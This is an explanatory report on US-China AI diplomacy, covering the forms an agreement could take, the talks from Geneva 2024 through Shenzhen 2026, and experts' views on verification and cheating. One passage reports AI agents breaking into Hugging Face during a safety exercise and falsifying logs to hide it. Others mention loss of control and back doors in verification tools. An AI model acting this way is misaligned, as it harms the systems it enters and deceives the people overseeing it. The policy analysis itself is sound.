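# Would China Join a US-Led International AI Agreement?

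## What a US-led AI agreement could be, and what the two governments have agreed so far

Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, comes from companies in the United States and China. The two governments compete over the technology, but since May 2024 they have also talked on and off about its shared dangers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the hacking of infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and out-of-control AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves). By early December 2026 the talks had led to a dialogue and an agreement to set up a direct line for AI emergencies, but no binding limit on what either country may build or use.

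Specialists disagree about whether China would go further if Washington led the way, partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. A US-led agreement can be any arrangement on AI that Washington drafts or convenes and then asks other states to accept. China would commit to much less by signing a joint statement than by joining a treaty with inspectors.

### The forms an agreement could take

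The easiest instrument for an American president to use is an executive order, which instructs federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. A later president can revoke it. It does not bind foreign governments, so China cannot "join" one. An order affects Chinese firms only indirectly, through agency rules on which chips American companies may sell them, who may rent them computing power, and which of their products the US government may buy.

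The Commerce Department tightened one such set of rules on 16 November 2026. The change covers advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It did not require China's agreement. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times (2026) reported, and China has rules of its own that it can use in response. On 30 November American officials warned companies that they could lose their assets under some new Chinese regulations if they obey US sanctions or export controls. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes the warning and the Chinese reply.

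On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outdoes people at almost everything, but the government's term covers all AI, including the chatbots and coding tools already in use. Technology executives signed a separate, voluntary accord alongside the order. Neither document gives Beijing anything to sign, because the order changes US federal terminology and the accord's signatories were companies, not states.

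Foreign governments can join a political declaration, which is a public statement of principles that states endorse without legal obligation. The US State Department launched one in 2023 on the military use of AI. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not. Endorsing it would not have required China to give up any capability, but it would have put China's name on a text that Washington wrote and let others hold China to its principles.

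Washington can also start with its friends. In a coalition of allies the members agree on rules, or on who may buy what, and China either stays outside as the country that the rules are aimed at or applies later on terms that others have settled. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, began this way in December 2025 without China. (China has since sponsored a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026.)

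Another option is a bilateral understanding, in which two leaders agree on a point and each government announces it, usually in its own words. Sometimes officials also sign a memorandum. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far takes this form. Such understandings are quick to reach, and China negotiates as an equal instead of as one invitee among many. Their weakness is that there are normally two texts, and nobody is responsible for making them match.

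A treaty would be legally binding and would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. States have usually used treaties to set limits on weapons and ways to verify them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### From talking to inspection

The form settles how firmly a promise binds. It settles less than one might think about what the promise is, since a treaty could oblige the parties merely to hold annual talks and an unwritten understanding could contain a real limit. It helps to rank the possible commitments separately, from lightest to heaviest:

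1. *Talking.* Officials exchange views on risks. Each side gives up some time and perhaps some political cover at home.
2. *Warning of incidents.* One government tells the other when an AI system has caused, or may be about to cause, serious harm. It gives up some secrecy, and it has to know what its own companies are doing.
3. *Sharing test methods.* Each side explains how it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. The other side learns what the testers look for, and possibly how capable the models are.
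4. *Accepting limits.* A government promises not to do something it could do, such as leaving a class of military decisions to machines or training models above a certain size. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI so that safety work can catch up, would be among the heaviest limits.
5. *Accepting inspection.* Foreigners, or instruments that foreigners trust, check data centres, chips or records.

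The further down this list a government goes, the more it usually loses if the other side cheats. But a government can give up less by promising not to do something that neither side wants to do than by honestly reporting an embarrassing accident. The one limit that both governments have put in writing probably rules out something that neither wants to do.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese state radio, as reported in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, described a deep, professional and constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance. The Chinese delegation said it was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, towards a global framework and standards. It also protested against American restrictions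 on China's AI sector. The White House's National Security Council described a candid and constructive exchange on how each country handles AI safety, and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Neither side announced a commitment.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts include this point. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (May 2026) treats the Lima statement as a result of the Geneva dialogue. That may be right, although the Geneva delegations met only once, six months before the presidents made the statement.

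The Lima sentence belongs at the fourth step as a commitment because it rules something out. But neither government has shown any sign of wanting to hand the launch decision to a machine, and the presidents did not define control or provide a way to check it. AI can also influence a nuclear decision without making it, for example by sorting the data a president uses to judge whether missiles are on the way. The same article summarises proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications as unrealistic. He would add detailed risk assessment procedures to the Lima consensus and bring in the other nuclear powers, but nobody has done either. Formal talks on AI risks stopped after Lima, and by the spring of 2026 two years had passed since the Geneva session.

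### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important results. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminal groups.

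The Chinese wording is compatible with that aim but does not adopt it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, writing during the visit, warned against using AI security to justify controls on scientific exchange or on open-source models, which anyone can download. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a need to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider range of safety topics than Bessent's. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, which the Chinese side did not confirm. The talks began in September.

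The September session was part of a trade negotiation. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of those consultations, which took place in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, the chairs were Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, who also run the tariff talks.

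Xi's state visit to Washington that same week produced the two governments' fullest written record on AI so far. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is three sentences long. The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

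China's Foreign Ministry included the same two items in a list of eight points of consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents", and the next exchange was to take place in November. The Chinese and American texts match closely in substance. Both include the dialogue, the channel and roughly the same date, and neither defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The American passage on AI is no more detailed.

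The two governments' accounts differ on the name. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. When asked, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference is small, but it shows how the two governments handle a point on which one claims agreement and the other would rather not contradict it in public. Someone who read only the American text would think that China had accepted the new term. The same caution applies to accounts of Shenzhen, where more than a name was at stake.

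The two governments handled military matters separately. According to China, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and a working group of the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. The Chinese Defence Ministry described the subject as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. These military talks could cover a rule on military AI, but neither government has announced putting one on the agenda.

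### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three descriptions of what they agreed on AI differ in scope.

Trump gave the first, on the day itself. He said both leaders were very interested in SI and thought it would be positive to have at least minimal guardrails. When a reporter asked what minimal guardrails would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who joined the two for a three-way meeting, was even vaguer, saying the leaders broadly agreed that some uses of AI deserve attention to prevent security threats.

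The Chinese account came through the state news agency Xinhua. In Global Times' version of the report, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not say that the two sides agreed to any of this, and it does not mention guardrails. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability", the phrase both governments now use for the relationship as a whole, but no one has said what the plan will contain on AI.

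The third description made headlines. On 20 November, back from Asia, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If that is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, which covered one decision about one kind of weapon, and applies to the use of force in general. It would also be the most substantial limit on AI that the two countries have agreed to.

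The evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not mention armed forces. Bessent's wording also changed during the interview, as AsiaOne quotes it. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

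The difference is large in practice. Under the first wording, a ship's defence system that picks which incoming missile to shoot at would need a person involved in every choice. Under the last, a commander who orders an operation and leaves every later choice to software would comply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Human involvement might also make no difference if commanders come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that this could happen under wartime pressure without clear limits, and that China's military wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries.

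It seems best to treat the Shenzhen understanding as a sincere American report of something the presidents said to each other. There is no public record of whether Beijing considers itself bound by it, or by which of Bessent's versions.

### The American position on international rules

The United States is not currently offering to lead a binding AI agreement, because President Trump does not want one. At the Shenzhen summit, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", but conceded that it has "some bad elements" and said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. In September, during Xi's visit, Trump said that the United States would not slow down and would not open up its lead to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

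This can be reconciled with the talk of guardrails, because everything Trump has accepted so far leaves American companies free to build what they like. A dialogue and a warning line do not slow AI development, and the administration already says it wants a human in the military chain of command. Bessent was fairly explicit about the reasoning after Shenzhen. He said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the list of commitments, the administration is willing to go as far as the third step and to accept those limits at the fourth that require it to give up little.

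In its public statements, China is more favourable to international rules than the United States. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep talking with the United States in the intergovernmental dialogue, and called for a fair global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* draws the same contrast between the presidents in Washington, where Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity and Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Such statements are easy to make while there is no draft agreement. Still, before China could join a US-led treaty, a different American government would have to propose one, or this one would have to change its mind.

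Some Americans would like to make such an agreement. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, which is still hypothetical. Congress can legislate for American companies, but it does not negotiate with Beijing.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

The White House had promised another session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue by November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department". UDN later wrote that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the session within the trade consultations. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*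 (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as set for that month. By early December, neither government nor the press seems to have reported that the session took place. It may have been held without publicity or postponed.

The AI dialogue is now part of the trade talks, and the same two chairmen lead discussions of AI, tariffs and rare earths. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. The new arrangement gives the AI dialogue access to people who meet often and can make decisions. But a breakdown over trade could also end the AI talks, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

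Nothing public shows that the incident channel works yet. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two countries were establishing it, according to a paraphrase in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to try to bring the channel closer to completion in Shenzhen. Neither government announced in its account of that meeting that the channel was open.

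A telephone line between Washington and Beijing would be easy to install but harder to use. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese power company, OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell the US government. US officials would then have had to decide whether the case was serious enough to report, and call someone in Beijing with the authority and technical knowledge to act. That person would also have had to believe them. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

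Each of these steps is unsettled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Several specialists suggested answers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He gave the example of an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan proposed a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The imagined break-in at the power company would call for an immediate warning by Triolo's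 standard, but might not by Chan's if the power stayed on. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thought that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

The published hopes for the dialogue agree on this point but differ on others. Bessent said on 10 November that the American side expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange is the third step on the list and is fairly ambitious for this administration.

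*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to Chinese state television, gives a Chinese version with three items, based partly on the word of a person involved in the negotiations. First, the two sides should agree on how to classify risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk". Second, they should settle which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and there should be some constraint on a side that fails to report. Third, the talks should let China take part fully and include the voices of more countries. The second item goes further than anything the White House has described, because it would make reporting a duty with a deadline and a consequence, rather than a courtesy. However, it comes from a media account, and the Chinese government has not publicly demanded it.

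Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now if the two countries discussed how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

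## The view that China would refuse, or sign and cheat

The most pessimistic forecast is that no serious agreement is possible. In *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, Goddard (2026) quoted a former Trump administration official who told Politico just before Xi's September visit, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," and doubted that there ever would be. Some people who hold this view expect China to reject any limit Washington proposes, while others expect it to sign and carry on in secret. Both groups give Washington the same advice, because in either case American companies that slowed down would do so alone.

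### Sacks and Trump on losing the lead

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" until May 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September, Washington was debating an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted to slow AI development worldwide and wrote that this would require China's cooperation. Sacks said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said the United States could not check Chinese promises about AI: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He predicted in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the Chinese would "race ahead" during an American pause.

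How much the US would risk by pausing depends on the size of its lead. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. On that estimate, a one-year American pause that China ignored would put China ahead. Trump gave a larger figure after the September summit, at least a year and maybe a year and a half, according to CBS News. A lead of that size would leave room for a modest slowdown, but Trump, who said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress", treats it as a reason to concede nothing.

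Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, republished from The Economist, quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". In NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026), White House correspondent Emily Feng summed up the argument of Trump and his advisers that China might make a promise, fail to keep it and use the time to overtake the US.

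Sacks does not object to talks. In May he said that some things might be in both countries' interest, and he cited the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a success. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported that he thought new cyber standards were possible because neither government wants "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", is an August 2026 analysis from a free-market think tank that takes a similar position. It favours dialogue and voluntary norms, which it compares to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. It warns that finance ministries will negotiate binding commitments because these look like results after a summit. People who hold this view can therefore support nearly everything the two governments have agreed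 so far, but they disagree with the optimists when a promise would hold American developers back.

### Why cheating might pay

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg put this view most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat", which they infer from China's incentives, its conduct under trade agreements and the history of other treaties.

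Cheating is worth the risk for a government if the gain from continuing in secret is larger than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. Those who expect China to cheat think the gain is very large and that the penalty and the chance of being caught are both small.

Dodge and Hochberg expect that no country will be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI, for both economic and military reasons. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them. If everyone else slowed down while China sped up, China could close the gap. The White House does not always act as if AI were that decisive, since it has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which Feng called "a big tension" in its policy.

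The chance of being caught depends on what an outsider could see. An inspector can count missiles. But the same AI model, Dodge and Hochberg point out, can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing in the inventory changes. They think the things that go into AI (computing time, engineers, electricity and the trained models themselves) are no easier to inspect or cap. (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, which the two then edited.)

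Dodge and Hochberg cite evasion of existing American chip controls as evidence. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that evasion is common, but also that prosecutors and journalists can find some of it without the access that an agreement might give inspectors. Much of the case depends on how much evasion a system designed to detect it would catch, which is a technical question. Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal, to deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools, would also require the United States to know where the chips are.

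Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would face little penalty at home for cheating because the rule of law binds only the American side. American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it. In China the Communist Party decides whether the rules apply, and an engineer who knew about a secret project could not turn to an independent court or a free press. Foreign governments might not impose much of a penalty either. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War, and the other powers knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg also call the Soviet record on arms control extremely poor. These precedents show that detecting violations is not enough to protect the side that complies, but they don't show that China would behave as Germany and the Soviet Union did. China's own record of keeping and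 breaking agreements is better evidence of what it would do.

The two forecasts in this camp fit together poorly. Dodge and Hochberg say China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control because it expects to gain by cheating, while Sacks says China has already rejected a slowdown. If Beijing wanted a treaty it could break, Amodei's essay gave it an opening, but the Foreign Ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". That looks more like refusal than a plan to sign and cheat. It is weak evidence, though, because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions, which Beijing could hardly have welcomed.

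Nuclear arms control is a better precedent for refusal. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that China has repeatedly said it will not join a new agreement with the United States and Russia. China has fewer warheads than either, so a cap near present levels would keep it behind. It is also behind in AI, with about one seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate cited in The Economist's article. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that is ahead in technology.

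### Geneva and the charge that Beijing talks for show

Talks may be useful to Beijing even if they produce no agreement, because Chinese companies can catch up in the meantime and Chinese diplomats can ask for chips. Americans who suspect Beijing of using talks this way usually point to the Geneva meeting of May 2024.

Four people who attended US-China talks on AI told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The delegation then quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. *MAD problem* gives a harsher account from people familiar with the talks, who say the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its chip controls. The Americans brought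 technical experts as well as security officials, while China sent political officials. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* adds that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats led the Chinese side, and reports critics' charge that Beijing will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, broadly agrees with the critics. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He thinks American warnings about AI may now give Beijing another opportunity, because Chinese companies could sell their models around the world while Americans argue among themselves about safety. American diplomats also recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022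 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China could likewise suspend talks on AI over an unrelated dispute.

These private accounts of Geneva seem to come mostly from the American side, and they differ on whether the Chinese changed the subject or refused to discuss it. The choice of delegates suggests that Beijing did not expect a technical discussion in 2024. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a concrete draft agreement.

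Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, explains the Chinese conduct differently. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits as a trap. If he is right, China might agree to something substantive once it is satisfied that there is no trap, which a government that was only performing would never do. Six months after Geneva, China accepted the Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". That supports his reading only slightly, because the promise required Beijing to give up almost nothing.

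Center himself thinks that since Geneva more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, China's leaders have talked about them more openly, and China has gained confidence from its capable models. Sebastian Mallaby, a British writer, told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in AI safety, but that people raised the subject unprompted when he toured four Chinese cities. He mostly met academics and people from technology companies, who don't decide what China signs.

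### The arms control negotiators and the US Senate

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed arms control negotiators in 2026 and titled the resulting post "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which in 2024 published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Liron Shapira, who had them on his podcast in late October, described the interviewees as "the top arms control negotiators". He summarised the finding more conditionally, saying there will be no treaty if the status quo continues.

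On the podcast, Jeremie Harris gave an American reason for this. He called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. That takes two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty that the president has signed. In 1999, for example, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States had signed three years earlier.

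An AI treaty with China would start with little support among US policymakers. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times in May that "almost no" US policymakers backed even formal discussions with China on AI governance. Semafor found that month that the disagreement does not follow party lines, so a president could not count on starting with a united party. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to a channel with Beijing but wanted to see the details first.

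A president can avoid the Senate by making a political understanding rather than a treaty, but a later president can drop it. This may give Beijing its own reason to doubt American promises, but it isn't evidence that China would cheat.

Like Sacks, Harris also said that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. But Harris and his brother do not think the United States should therefore give up on a deal. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a deadly AI accident, and want Washington to prepare the means of enforcement now. In July, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had treated Harris's position as a sign that other China hawks might favour agreements once they understood the risks.

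### Refusing one plan, and signing without trust

Sacks's phrase "already rejected" overstates what China has publicly refused. Shortly before the September summit, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. That is a condition for talks, though it could also be an excuse to avoid them. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

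Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down on terms that put it permanently in second place, but that Washington could bring it to a mutual deal. China's refusal to join nuclear talks fits this explanation as well as it fits Sacks's. In both cases China would be rejecting a limit that kept it behind, so its refusal to join those talks is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that did not keep it behind.

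The other reply is that an agreement does not require trust if keeping it suits both sides. The United States made arms control agreements with the Soviet Union while the two were enemies. Feng observes that it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could turn on humanity, including its makers. A government has less reason to run a secret project that might also harm it, but this reduces the incentive to cheat only if Beijing believes in the danger.

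The reply is strongest for agreements where cheating would gain little. The ChinaFile contributor who reported the charge of performance suggests that both countries could screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. China would gain nothing obvious by secretly letting dangerous orders through. But a side that broke a pause in frontier AI could take the lead. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against an unverified pause but much weaker against DNA screening or a warning line, and his own remarks in May suggest that he would accept something of the kind.

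Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) asks for less than an agreement. It argues that each side should see enough of what the other fears, and how the other is responding, that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, did not expect a treaty from the September talks either. It wanted the two governments to share their concerns there about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot reliably stop. Even Center, after his experience in Geneva, sees room for cooperation on narrow national security risks. He advised the American negotiators to keep expectations low and to have a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to.

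## The view that China would join a narrow and reciprocal deal

Even many sceptics would accept DNA screening or a warning line, and more hopeful specialists in both countries would start with similarly small steps. Most of these specialists agree that a broad treaty is out of reach for now, but they think the two governments can cooperate where both face the same danger and neither has to give up an advantage.

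### What Chinese specialists propose

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beyond the AI Race* that calls for sweeping cooperation frameworks "may be unrealistic" while trust is so low. Writing around the time of Trump's May visit, she proposed beginning with exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint exercises simulating an AI failure, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. She worries most that one government will mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack, and will have very little time to find out which it was.

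By September she was criticising both governments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had not published a clear agenda, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. The three items Yuyuan Tantian later proposed are the closest China has come to an agenda so far.

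Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out the conditions most fully. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, says that China will not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. She asks for three things:

- *Reciprocity.* Both sides would exchange test methods and incident reports. China could support common formats and terms, but not one country's test results as an international standard, and not intrusive audits of training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
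- *Boundaries.* The talks would cover high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and would not become a reason to restrict civilian AI.
- *Openness.* The United Nations and developing countries would have a part in making the rules.

In August, she added in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (2026) that cooperation "need not wait for broad strategic trust". However, her conditions would limit the deal, because without access to models, an outsider could do little to check what a Chinese company says about its own tests.

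The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that these scholars do not speak for the government, but says such views help shape the domestic debate. Both of Cai's articles appeared in the state-owned China Daily, which suggests at least that officials did not object to them.

### The American case for acting in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does, and the two would share what they learned. Americans know more about testing frontier models. Chinese regulators have four years' experience requiring companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks they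 did this without dramatically slowing innovation.

Sheehan thinks none of this requires trust. The Americans need not believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes some danger very seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side understands the danger and has worked on it. He expects that without such contact, leaders in each country will assume the other has dropped safety to go faster.

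Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, draw a strict rule from Sheehan's idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They say that the dialogue should not be a negotiation, and that neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other did. They disagree with Chris McGuire, who wants the talks to aim at agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's.

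They also want to keep chips out of the talks, as does McGuire. Sheehan goes further and says that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser export controls. In China, safety and chips are harder to separate. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at its AI governance centre, describes chips as the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Xiao asks only for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

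### What rivals can share

How much an exchange helps a rival depends on the topic. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of joint safety research. The research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, or expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

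They then compared four areas of research against these dangers and found verification methods and protocols (written procedures and standards) easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations of what models can do. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. A verification method usually confirms a claim already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, whereas an evaluation looks for something new. Verification also has risks. Inspectors in a data centre would see its hardware and security systems, and a partner who helped build the checking tool could leave a back door and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

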